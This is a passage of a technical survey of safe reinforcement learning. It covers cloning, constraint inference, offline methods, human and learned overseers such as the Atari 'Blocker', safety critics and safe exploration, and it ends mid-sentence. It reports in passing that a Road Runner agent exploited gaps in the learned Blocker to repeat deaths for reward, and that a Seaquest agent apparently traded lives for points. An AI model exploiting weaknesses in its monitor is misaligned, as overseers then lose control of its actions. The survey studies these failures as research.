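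The theorem applies to any algorithm that learns only from expert data and produces a similarly simple policy. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies. In stable systems, committing to several actions at a time, a common technique in robotics, can avoid the problem. Cloning also works if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. Collecting these wider demonstrations carries its own risk, because someone has to drive near the kerb to record how to get away from it. Abbeel and Ng's pilot destroyed a rotor head while gathering data of roughly this kind.

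These are worst-case results, and cloning often works. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that policies trained on human demonstrations have solved tasks that competing reinforcement learning methods could not. But it warns that a policy with a low error rate on recorded data can still fail in use if the demonstrations don't cover the states the robot meets. Another option is to let the agent stop when conditions no longer match the demonstrations. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) gives guarantees for this approach that hold however the dynamics have changed.

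A learner that copies demonstrations is also limited by the quality of its teacher. García and Fernández note that it can improve by exploring beyond the demonstrations, but it then again reaches states for which it has no example.

### Inferring the rule behind safe behaviour

*Inverse constraint learning* tries to infer the rules an expert followed from demonstrations, assuming that the expert was maximising a known reward while obeying them. A driver who keeps two metres away from parked cars, for example, is presumably following a rule, and a learner that inferred it could apply it on streets the demonstrations didn't cover.

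*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes an algorithm that infers a constraint from an expert's demonstrations. The algorithm trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under its current estimate of the constraint. It then adjusts the estimate so that it best separates the states this policy visits, which it marks as forbidden, from those the expert visited, which it marks as allowed, and trains the policy again.

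Inferring constraints from demonstrations is difficult because many constraints can explain the same behaviour. Suppose an expert who wants the shortest route walks straight to a post, turns, and walks straight to the goal. A thin wall ending at the post would explain the detour, but so would a large pond with one corner there. If a robot assumed there was only a wall, it could walk into the pond. If it instead assumed that everywhere the expert didn't go was forbidden, it could never go anywhere new.

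The expert may also have made the detour out of personal preference, such as a dislike of mud, rather than for safety. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that all demonstrations come from one type of expert with a known reward. Its method groups demonstrations by the experts' preferences and looks for constraints that all the groups share.

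In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) learn about forbidden states from safe demonstrations alone. Their method learns a dynamics model and uses it to simulate small random changes to the expert's actions. If a changed path would have earned more reward, a perfectly optimal expert would have taken it unless it was forbidden, so at least one state on it must violate the constraint. This argument does not identify which state, and in practice the method raises the average danger score of the whole path. The argument also assumes a perfect expert, a known reward and an accurate model, and Zhang and colleagues do not expect these conditions to hold exactly.

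In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions averaged 0.71 for the new method, where 1 would be a perfect match. An earlier method, ICSDICE, averaged 0.43, although it also had data from possibly unsafe behaviour. A planner that used the new method's maps still broke the constraint on 4% to 9% of time steps. Some of these violations came from clipping corners, which a planner with the true map also did sometimes. In the Disk maze, however, the planner had no violations with the true map but broke the constraint on 8% of time steps with the learned one.

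A learned limit can also be too strict or too loose. In one task, a simulated robot had to stay above −3 on a line, and the algorithms only had to find that number. A simpler version of Zhang and colleagues' approach put the limit at −2.05, which rules out some safe positions. ICSDICE put it at −3.99, which would let the robot go almost a full unit past the true limit.

### Learning from data without accidents

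*Offline safe reinforcement learning* trains a policy entirely from a fixed log, which removes the danger of exploration during training. But most of the algorithms estimate future costs from unsafe examples in the log, and operators of dangerous machines try hard not to produce such examples.

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, removed all the unsafe data from logs for 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks and trained six existing methods on the rest. An agent counted as safe on a task if its average cost was at most 10 per episode. The best of the six methods was safe on three tasks, and two methods were safe on none.

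A state can be safe at the moment and still lead inevitably to an accident, as when a follower is closing too fast to stop. Suppose engineers halt a robot whenever it is about to hit something. The last state in each recording carries no penalty, although the robot would have hit the obstacle without the intervention. A learner that treats this state as safe may return to it after deployment, when nobody is there to intervene.

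Their remedy, PROCO, begins with a written description of the danger. A large language model turns the description into a program that labels states as safe or unsafe, and it is told to make the program stricter than the actual rule. If the rule forbids touching a vase, for instance, the program might also flag any position close to one. The program must flag all the real unsafe samples (up to 100) that Xue and colleagues held back for this check, as well as a moderate share of the safe log. If it fails, the language model tries again.

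PROCO then trains several models of the dynamics and uses them to simulate accidents that start from recorded states. To find the doomed states, it gives every state s a number h(s), positive if the program flags the state and zero or negative if it doesn't. It then estimates

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), worst over s′ of [min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]},

where s′ ranges over the next states that the different models predict. The minimum selects the best available escape, and the "worst" takes the least favourable prediction. If γ is close enough to 1 and the predictions are right, Q is positive for every action in a doomed state, because no escape works.

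The strict labels help because model errors accumulate. A wider margin around each danger means that a doomed state reaches a flagged one in fewer simulated steps. Xue and colleagues combined PROCO with three of the existing methods:

| Method | Safe tasks (of 17), alone | With PROCO | Average cost per episode, alone | With PROCO | Average normalised reward, alone | With PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
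| LSPC | 2 | 8 | 70 | 14 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 | 12 | 50 | 7 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 | 15 | 107 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The improvement is large, but all three methods lost at least half of their reward, and a "safe" agent could still have some violations. The missing knowledge came from the written description and the unsafe samples, not from the safe log. Safety also suffered when Xue and colleagues left out either the extra strictness or the checks. No proof supports the language model's program, so in Fulton and Platzer's terms it is ad hoc. PROCO's strongest theorem assumes that the true dynamics always lie among the models' predictions, which Xue and colleagues concede rarely holds. A weaker theorem allows for model error, but its bound becomes less useful as the error grows.

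### Simulators and the SOOPER algorithm

A policy trained in a simulator may fail wherever the simulator is wrong. One remedy is to vary the simulated physics during training, for example the friction or the length of a robot's torso, and to penalise the policy where the variants predict different next states. The resulting policy is cautious where the simulator is unreliable, at least in the respects that someone thought to vary. It usually performs below its potential, so the designer will want to improve it on the real machine.

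Fine-tuning can make an initially safe policy unsafe. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) gave several algorithms the same cautious policy and continued training under different dynamics. Standard constrained algorithms exceeded their cost budgets on some tasks. These algorithms have to change the policy to improve it, and they keep no copy of the safe version to fall back on.

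Wendl and colleagues' own algorithm, SOOPER, does keep one, which they call the prior policy. Before each action, SOOPER adds up the discounted cost so far, C, and a cautious estimate of the cost still to come. It lets the learner act only if

C + γᵗQ(s, a) < d,

where d is the budget and Q(s, a) is the estimated cost of taking the learner's proposed action a and then following the prior policy from there on. Otherwise the prior policy chooses the action. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the budget is 25 and the cost so far is 14. If the estimate for the proposed action is 8, the total is 22 and the learner may act. If the estimate is 12, the total is 26 and the prior policy takes over.

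The estimates come from an ensemble of neural networks that SOOPER trains to predict the dynamics. SOOPER raises the estimated cost where the networks disagree, so the prior policy takes over sooner in unfamiliar states. The learner trains mostly in simulated runs of this model. A simulated run ends whenever the prior policy would take over, and the learner receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there. The learner therefore gains from staying in control only where it can outperform the prior policy. It also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, which yields the data needed to relax the restrictions later.

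Wendl and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every training episode, with probability at least 1 − δ for a chosen small δ. The main idea of the proof is that SOOPER lets the learner act only after checking that the prior policy could take over on the next step and finish within budget. A second theorem shows that the learner's average shortfall against the best policy within the budget shrinks towards zero. Earlier methods with safety guarantees, such as those that use Gaussian processes to find safe settings, typically handle only a few parameters.

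This is a probabilistic guarantee about a budget, so it still permits accidents. Wendl and colleagues list constraints on particular states as future work.

In experiments, SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training on all five tasks with changed dynamics. Its final performance matched or exceeded that of every other method that also stayed within budget. It also worked with camera images as input, and with a prior policy trained on 2 million recorded steps instead of in a simulator. In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with control decisions made 60 times a second. Starting from a prior policy trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled that policy's reward across five repetitions while keeping average cost within the limit. It also improved on a second prior policy, trained on about ten minutes of driving data from the real car.

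Wendl and colleagues also compared SOOPER's prior policy with a simpler fallback, a hand-written rule that braked the robot, in a navigation task where they had halved the size of the goal. Braking kept the robot within budget, but learning was slower than with SOOPER. Versions that started from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes. A prior policy can therefore help the learner find reward as well as avoid unsafe behaviour.

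### How far can the assumptions be checked?

SOOPER's safety theorem assumes that the prior policy is already safe. This policy must stay within the budget under every version of the dynamics that the initial model allows. With high probability, its expected future cost from every state must also be no higher than that of the best policy within the budget.

A designer can check part of this by running the prior policy on the real machine and recording the costs. This is slow when accidents are rare, because showing with 95% confidence that a policy crashes less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without a crash. The runs also begin in ordinary states, but the learner may hand over control in a state the prior policy would never have reached by itself, such as a fast approach to a tyre. Cloned policies have the same weakness.

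The theorem also assumes that the learned model is *well calibrated*, which means that, with high probability, the true dynamics lie within the model's error margins for all states and actions at once. Engineers can test this on recordings kept out of training, and widen the margins if they are too narrow. But they can't run this test in states without recordings, where the margins matter most. Networks trained on the same data can agree with one another and all be wrong. Wendl and colleagues found the ensemble's estimates reliable in practice, but their evidence covers only the tasks they tried.

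The proof also requires known limits on how sharply the dynamics, rewards and costs can change between nearby states. The paper's own race car does not meet this condition, because its cost jumps from zero to a positive value as soon as the moving car comes within a tyre's radius. The hardware results therefore support the algorithm, but the theorem does not cover them.

SOOPER seems to tolerate some broken assumptions. It still stayed within budget when Wendl and colleagues added a kind of random disturbance that the theorem doesn't cover, up to an eighth of each control's full range. They attribute this to a sufficiently conservative prior policy, so the designer still has to judge how conservative that policy must be for states the learner hasn't yet visited.

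## Can a human overseer prevent every accident?

A person watching an agent learn can intervene in states that no recording or simulator covered, and doesn't need a written definition of danger. But the help has to come before the accident, so the agent must know when to ask for it or the person must notice the danger in time.

### Agents that ask for help

In 1997 Clouse let a learning agent ask a teacher which action to take. In one version the agent asked on a fixed share of steps, spread evenly over training. In another it asked whenever its table gave all the available actions nearly equal values, on the assumption that it did not yet know which was best. That assumption fails in a maze, where a wrong move adds only a step or two to the path. The true values are nearly equal everywhere, so the agent keeps asking about choices it has already learned. The agent can also fail to ask when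 it needs help. A delivery robot that has not yet crashed on its shortcut rates the shortcut well above the alternative, so it would not ask.

García and Fernández had the agent hand control to a teacher in unfamiliar situations. The agent stores situations it has come through safely, and the teacher acts only when the nearest of these is further from the present state than a threshold θ. Suppose the cruise-control agent has safely handled gaps of 20 metres and more, θ is 5 metres, and only the gap counts towards the distance. The agent then drives alone until the gap falls below 15 metres. If it is closing at 20 metres per second at that point, the teacher would have to slow it by more than 13 metres per second every second to avoid a crash, which is harder than an ordinary car can brake.

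A smaller θ brings the teacher in earlier but also more often. In 2013, García and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with a risk estimate that rises smoothly with distance. This estimate sets the probability of following the teacher, so the teacher sometimes helps before the distance reaches the old threshold. Distance still measures how unfamiliar a state is rather than how dangerous it is.

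Other early systems let the teacher decide when to intervene. In one from 2013, a person watched a robot and pressed a joystick button when it did badly. This penalised the robot and gave the person control, who then drove it somewhere suitable and let it continue. The robot did not have to recognise when it needed help, but the person had to watch all the time and had no rule for when to step in.

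### The 2017 Atari experiment

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether a person could prevent every accident by watching only the start of training. As an agent learned to play three Atari games, a human overseer saw each action before it took effect and could replace a catastrophic one with a safe one. The agent received a penalty whenever this happened. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the overseer's decisions and took over the job permanently.

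Nothing in an Atari game does real harm, so the researchers chose some outcomes to count as catastrophes. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A different move at the last moment could prevent any of these, so the overseer needed no skill at the game.

Two of the researchers oversaw play for 4.5 hours, with the games slowed down. The Blocker then supervised another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. Saunders and colleagues set it to block too much rather than too little.

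Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents with oversight caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked unchanged on agents with other learning algorithms, and even on one that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, oversight cut the death rate fifty-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but the lower rate would still mean about 1,000 deaths over 10 million frames.

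An earlier Road Runner Blocker did much worse. It kept deaths rare for most of training, but after about 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent had reached a situation that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the Blocker failed to prevent deaths there. A well-timed death can earn extra points in this game, so the agent learned to repeat it.

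The same thing could happen elsewhere, because a Blocker learns from the states that a beginner visits but later has to judge states that only a more experienced agent reaches. If it wrongly allows an action that earns reward, the agent will tend to find that action by trial and error. The overseers had also made mistakes, even with the game slowed down. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001.

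### Why the penalised agent never stopped

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that lost points for catastrophes but that nobody blocked after the human phase ended. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn in an episode, so unlike the delivery robot's penalty, it was not too small. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the games.

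*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) explains how an agent can forget to avoid catastrophes. In a Q-learning table, a disastrous action keeps its low value until the agent tries it again. A neural network stores its estimates in shared weights, so learning about one state can change the estimates for others. Once an agent avoids catastrophes, they become a vanishing share of its training data, and training no longer keeps their estimated values low. The policy can then drift back towards the catastrophe, and the agent has to experience it again to relearn to avoid it.

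Saunders and colleagues checked this in Pong by counting how often a blocked agent *attempted* a catastrophe:

| How the agent chose its actions | Attempts per episode while learning continued | Attempts per episode with learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| With some randomness | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always its highest-rated action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the agent's random choices did not reduce its attempts at catastrophic actions, so those choices were probably not the main cause. The attempts fell only when learning stopped. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. The Blocker did not have this problem because it was a separate network that had finished training.

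### What does the watching cost?

Saunders and colleagues estimated the overseer's time as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs per observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations that go by for each such example. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. This gives about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

The figure is low because a beginner at Pong constantly attempts catastrophes. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid them, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the overseer had started with an agent this careful, collecting 120 examples to teach a Blocker that one strip of the screen is forbidden would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break. Even at a tenth of a second per observation, which Saunders and colleagues treat as the human limit, it would have taken about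 two weeks.

With this method, a careful agent takes more human time to oversee than a reckless one. Dangers that appear late in a task also lengthen the oversight. Montezuma's Revenge, for example, is a game of many rooms with ledges to fall from. An agent of that period might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room, and Saunders and colleagues estimated that watching it would take a year or more.

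One proposal is to use agents that look for catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them. Another is to call the person only when the agent approaches unfamiliar states. But then the agent must never miss a new danger, which is the problem Clouse's agent already had.

### When is asking enough?

Theorists have since worked out when an agent can safely ask for help less and less often. Plaut and colleagues proved that it can't do so in general by dividing the possible situations into many small regions, where advice about one gives no information about the others. Suppose an agent faces a million decisions between two actions, spread evenly over 10,000 regions, but asks only 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least 9,000 regions, and about half of its guesses are wrong, which makes about 450,000 wrong guesses. If each has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe,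 the agent's chance of avoiding one is about 1 in 77,000.

When a mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, Plaut and colleagues' algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that agree with the mentor's answers. Before acting on one, it checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar enough situation. If not, it asks the mentor. This resembles García and Fernández's distance rule, with an added check on the action. The similarity threshold comes from a formula that includes the planned number of decisions.

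The agent may still ask a very large number of questions. When actions have permanent effects, Plaut and colleagues give an upper bound that grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a car whose situation is described by two dimensions, gap and relative speed, could ask on up to 10% of its first million steps. With ten dimensions, the limit is 53%, and it would take 10²² steps to fall to 10%.

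Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect that starting with a set of recordings could considerably reduce the number of questions, but the method also needs an exact measure of how far a situation is from familiar ones. The guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so it has little value if the mentor crashes. They suggest that it may be better not to automate a high-stakes task if no mentor can do it safely almost every time.

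Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose an agent that needs no measure of distance. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's beliefs allow for rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever the total reward it expects, on a scale where steady perfect reward counts as 1, falls to −1 or below. It must do so once it assigns permanent disaster a probability of at least 2/(L + 1), which is 0.2% if L is 999. It also lets mentors take over at random times, less and less often, to explore.

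Ebtekar and Cohen proved that if L is large enough, the agent acting on its own never causes a given kind of event before a mentor has caused it. The L their proof requires doubles with each extra bit needed to describe the event. This mentor only has to know a safe action, whereas Saunders and colleagues' overseer had to recognise each catastrophic one. However, the agent avoids beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones, and no computer could run it exactly.

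### Robots that learn from takeovers

The largest change in practice since 2017 is that some robots now learn fast enough for a person to watch all of their training. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot in under 15 minutes each, without a reward signal. One task was to move forward without hitting anything, including people who suddenly stepped in front. The robot chose an action every 0.2 seconds, or about 4,500 actions in 15 minutes, and the person could take over at any of them. The algorithm learned to give the person's action a value of +1 and the action it replaced −1, and passed these values back to earlier states.

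Overseers also have faults. In Peng and colleagues' simulated driving tests, the trained program that stood in for the human expert crashed in about 10% of episodes. *ROVE* (2026) treats human takeovers of humanoid robots as data of mixed quality and cites earlier work in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover caused sudden jumps in a robot's movements.

People may also step in for reasons other than danger. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three object-handling tasks, for about 200,000 steps in all. The robot's current action was about as good when people took over as when they didn't. People tended to step in after progress had stalled or gone backwards, and their corrections were often poor. A Blocker trained on such takeovers might learn to recognise a stuck robot instead of a dangerous action. But getting stuck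 was probably the usual problem in these tasks, and people may well react differently when a collision is near.

Several groups have tried to reduce the operator's work. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long a person can supervise training. Their system, AutoSERL, uses a single demonstration to guide the robot and recover from failures. *UniIntervene* (2026) detects unproductive exploration and steers the robot back to a promising state. It needed 57% fewer human interventions than earlier methods.

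Its successor, described by Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *UniIntervene++*, learns when to help while the robot is still training. A scheduler chooses between three controllers: the robot's own policy, a correction towards a demonstrated path, and a task-specific program that uses estimated object positions. The scheduler's reward is the task's reward minus penalties for using help and for taking a long time. It must periodically leave the robot unassisted to measure how good the robot's own policy has become. A person can override all three controllers.

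Lin and colleagues compared four systems on five real tasks, such as plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. In HIL-SERL, the oldest of the four, an operator corrects the agent throughout training.

| System | Average success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
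| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

On a ring-moving task, the robot's own policy was in control 36% of the time early in training and 91% by the end. But when Lin and colleagues removed the task-specific program, the success rate fell to zero on both tasks they tried. So whoever supplies that program does some of the operator's former work.

### Steering less, but still watching

These systems ease the human labour problem from 2017. UniIntervene++ needed between 29 and 131 minutes of training per task, so a person can watch all of it without training a Blocker to take over halfway. The ring task took the longest, and the operator controlled 0.3% of its steps, or about 24 seconds in total.

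But the 2017 cost formula counts time spent watching rather than steering. Lin and colleagues report that people took over mainly in early exploration, when the robot could enter unsafe states. Someone has to keep watching to catch those moments. Staying alert may even become harder when an operator has to act for only 24 seconds in over two hours.

UniIntervene++ also automates help with the task more than protection from harm. The scheduler's reward has no separate penalty for danger, and the reported results are success rates, not accident counts, so they can't show whether the system matches the zero catastrophes that Saunders and colleagues achieved in Pong.

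Shorter training doesn't solve the problem of rare dangers. The longest run in Lin and colleagues' tests was 82,000 steps. If a hazard comes up once in 100,000 steps on average, a run of that length has a 44% chance of never encountering it. The overseer would then have nothing to correct, and the robot might first encounter the hazard after the overseer had left.

Human reaction time also sets a limit that better algorithms do not change. In the 0.8 seconds that the Pong overseers needed per observation, a car at 30 metres per second travels 24 metres. Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem by slowing the games down and choosing only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent. Such a correction cannot prevent a crash when a car is closing too fast to stop, so the overseer would have to step in several seconds earlier, when the road ahead might still look clear.

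## Can an agent learn to recognise danger for itself?

Unlike a human overseer, a learned predictor of danger doesn't tire, and it can check every action in a fraction of a second, so it could step in much sooner. Some methods learn to predict danger from recorded failures. Others start from a small region that the designer knows to be safe and extend it step by step, so the agent need never fail if its assumptions hold.

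In what García and Fernández called risk-directed exploration, some early agents avoided whatever they predicted poorly, but this does not steer an agent away from a crash it can predict well. Later methods try to predict the failure itself.

### What a safety critic estimates

A *safety critic* is a learned function Q(s, a) that estimates how likely the agent is to fail if it takes action a in state s and then carries on with its usual policy. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, define it as a discounted chance of failure. Each state has a label c, which is 1 if the state is a failure and 0 otherwise, and a failure ends the episode. Then

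Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and E stands for the average over what might happen. A failed state scores 1, a state one step before a certain failure scores γ, and a state two steps before it scores γ².

Training works much as in Q-learning. The agent stores each step with its label, and training moves a neural network's estimate of Q(s, a) towards the right-hand side of the equation. Higher estimates of danger therefore spread backwards from recorded failures to the states that led to them. If the store contains no failures, every label is zero, and the network can fit the data perfectly by rating every action as safe.

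Before each action, the agent compares Q with a threshold ε. If Q is higher, it blocks the action and either tries another or hands control to a *recovery policy*. The discount factor γ and the threshold determine how early the warning comes. For one navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues set γ to 0.8 and ε to 0.3. An inevitable crash five steps ahead scores 0.33 and triggers the block, while one six steps ahead scores 0.26 and does not. In a maze task, with γ at 0.5 and ε at 0.15, an inevitable crash triggers the block only two steps ahead. A higher γ gives earlier warnings, but when the researchers raised it too far, high values spread so widely that the critic's estimates hardly separated safe states from unsafe ones.

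### Intrinsic fear

An earlier method used predictions of danger to set a penalty instead of blocking actions. Lipton and colleagues wanted to stop neural networks from forgetting catastrophes they had learned to avoid. They trained a second network, the fear model, to estimate the probability of a catastrophe within the next k steps. After each catastrophe, the last k states went into a store of dangerous states and the earlier ones into a store of safe states. The fear model's training batches drew equally from both stores, so dangerous examples stayed common however long ago the last catastrophe was. The agent learned from its ordinary reward minus a penalty of λ times the fear model's output.

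The best value of k depends on how early the agent has to react. Five steps were enough in a simple game in which a player earns more reward higher up a hill but falls off if it goes too far. In Cart-Pole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, a small k worked on some runs and failed on others. In the failed runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves, when it was too late to keep the pole from falling. Lipton and colleagues therefore used 20 steps. To choose k, a designer needs to know roughly how long before a failure the agent must react, which is knowledge about the task's dynamics.

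In the hill game, all the agents with a fear model eventually stopped dying. In the Atari game Asteroids, they had fewer catastrophes than ordinary agents, but in Seaquest they scored more points and died about as often. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the Seaquest agent may have learned to trade lives for points. The fear penalty, like any penalty, fails if the reward is large enough.

Their main theorem shows that the fear penalty lowers average reward by at most λ times the share of time that the best policy spends near danger. The theorem does not limit the number of catastrophes, so intrinsic fear is a soft constraint.

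### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan and colleagues used a separate policy for each aim. The task policy maximises reward and ignores safety. The recovery policy learns to choose actions that lower the critic's estimate of danger, and it takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action whose estimated danger is above the threshold. The algorithm then records the result of the recovery policy's action as if it came from the proposed action, so the task policy can learn what its proposals lead to. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

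The critic's knowledge comes from failures that the researchers produced on purpose. Before training, simple controllers steered the agents into the nearest obstacle, or shook a gripper near some blocks until they were likely to topple. In the hardware test, a surgical research robot had only camera images to guide the tip of its arm to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. The table covers five of the seven tasks. A range in the last column means that Thananjeyan and colleagues tested two versions of the recovery policy.

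| Task | Steps recorded before training | Recorded steps with a violation | Share of later violations with the recovery policy already in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83–86% |
| Maze, from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 58–72% |
| Lifting a block without toppling others | 20,000 | 363 | 95–98% |
| The same, with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 27–55% |
| Surgical robot avoiding obstacles | 6,000 | 649 | 0% |

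Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that people can supervise this stage, so the failures are at least controlled. The method may need fewer failures than the table suggests. In the block-lifting task, it still did well with 1,000 recorded steps, which would contain about 18 violations at the same rate. It did much worse without advance training of the critic and recovery policy.

The researchers measured success by the number of completed tasks per violation. Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better on this measure than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times better on the robot, where each method was run three times. However, they tuned γ and ε separately for each task to maximise this ratio, and on a real machine that tuning would itself cause violations.

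The last column of the table shows two kinds of error. In the block-lifting task, the critic nearly always flagged the danger before a violation, but the recovery policy could not prevent it, perhaps because the warning came too late. On the surgical robot, the critic did not trigger a takeover before any of the collisions. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a human supervisor where recovery is hard to learn. This might help with the blocks, but the supervisor would not have been called before any of the robot's collisions.

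### Overestimating danger on purpose

Designers would rather a critic overestimate danger than underestimate it. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) builds this bias into training by pushing the critic's estimates up for actions the current policy would choose and down for actions already in the data. Untried actions therefore tend to look more dangerous than they are. At each step the agent draws up to 100 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if every candidate is above the risk threshold.

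The method needs no recorded failures in advance, only a signal when a failure happens. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that the agent must fail a few times during training. In simulated tasks that included pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs without falling, their agents failed up to 50% less often than agents trained with earlier methods and earned similar or better reward.

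They also proved a bound on the probability of failure after every policy update. With high probability, it is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)γε_C/(1 − γ)²,

where χ is the failure probability that the designer allows, ζ is sampling error, Δ is the critic's average overestimate, δ limits how much each update changes the policy, and ε_C measures how much the new policy's actions can alter the risk in any state. With γ at 0.99 and both δ and ε_C at 0.01, the last term is about 14. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound is then useful only if the overestimate cancels nearly all of that term. To check whether it does, an engineer would need the true failure probabilities, which are what the critic is trying to estimate.

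When Bharadhwaj and colleagues set χ to zero, the agents still failed quite often early in training, though the failure rate dropped quickly after about 500 episodes. The researchers attribute the early failures mainly to the critic's errors at that stage. The theorem does not fully account for these errors, so the reduction in failures is better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

### Expanding a region known to be safe

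Confidence-bound methods try to learn what is dangerous without needing any failures. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) tests one such method on a rover exploring unknown terrain. Every location has a safety value that must stay above a threshold h, and the rover can measure this value only by going there. The value might be how far the slope is below the steepest one the rover can climb. The rover starts in a small set of locations that the designer knows to be safe.

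A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that turns the measurements so far into predictions about other locations, assuming that nearby locations have similar values. For each location s it gives an estimate μ(s) and an uncertainty σ(s). The basic rule is to visit s only if

μ(s) − βσ(s) ≥ h,

where β sets the degree of caution.

Suppose h is 0, β is 2, and the rover measures a value of 1.0 where it stands, with negligible error. Before any measurement, the model's prediction for every location has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the model, the correlation between the values at two locations d metres apart is k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), with a length scale ℓ of 10 metres. After the measurement, the prediction for a location d metres from the rover has mean μ = k and standard deviation σ = √(1 − k²).

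- At four metres, μ is 0.92 and σ is 0.385, so the cautious estimate is 0.92 − 0.77 = 0.15, and the rover may go there.
- At five metres, μ is 0.88 and σ is 0.47, so the cautious estimate is 0.88 − 0.94 = −0.06, and it may not.

The rover drives four metres and measures, say, 0.9. The two measurements together raise the cautious estimate at five metres to 0.79, so that location becomes available too.

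Turchetta and colleagues' algorithm, SafeMDP, assesses a new location by taking the cautious safety estimate at a location already in the safe set and subtracting L times the distance between them, where L is an assumed limit on how fast safety can change. It also requires a safe route there and back, so the rover can't drive into a crater it can't leave. It visits the location whose safety is most uncertain among the permitted ones that might enlarge the safe set. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SafeMDP explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, without ever violating the safety limit. The proof assumes that the rover can predict exactly where each move will take it.

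### When the constants are wrong

This guarantee depends on the starting set and on constants such as ℓ and L, which someone has to supply. Suppose the terrain is rougher than the designer thought, with a true length scale of 2 metres instead of 10. According to the rover's model, the step to four metres has a 0.8% chance of reaching an unsafe location. The true chance is about 45%, because a measurement four metres away contains almost no information about such rough ground.

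If the designer makes the opposite error and assumes 2 metres when the true value is 10, the cautious estimate falls below zero less than a metre from the starting point. On a map with one-metre squares, the rover could never leave its first square.

Engineers can estimate the constants from measurements, but those measurements come from the safe region. A long length scale fits data from a flat plain very well, even if the plain ends at a cliff. A designer who suspects cliffs can choose pessimistic constants, but the agent will then explore less.

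So both families still use ad hoc knowledge. A safety critic needs failures in its data, and someone must choose its discount factor and threshold. A confidence-bound method can learn without failures, but only because the designer has already made assumptions about the starting region and how quickly safety changes.

### A barrier learned from data

SafeMDP works with a finite list of states. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, go much further in scale, up to a simulated humanoid with 376 state variables. While the policy trains, their algorithm also learns a *barrier function* B, which is low in the starting state and high in unsafe states. If B starts at no more than η, is at least ν in every unsafe state, and rises by at most c per step on average, then

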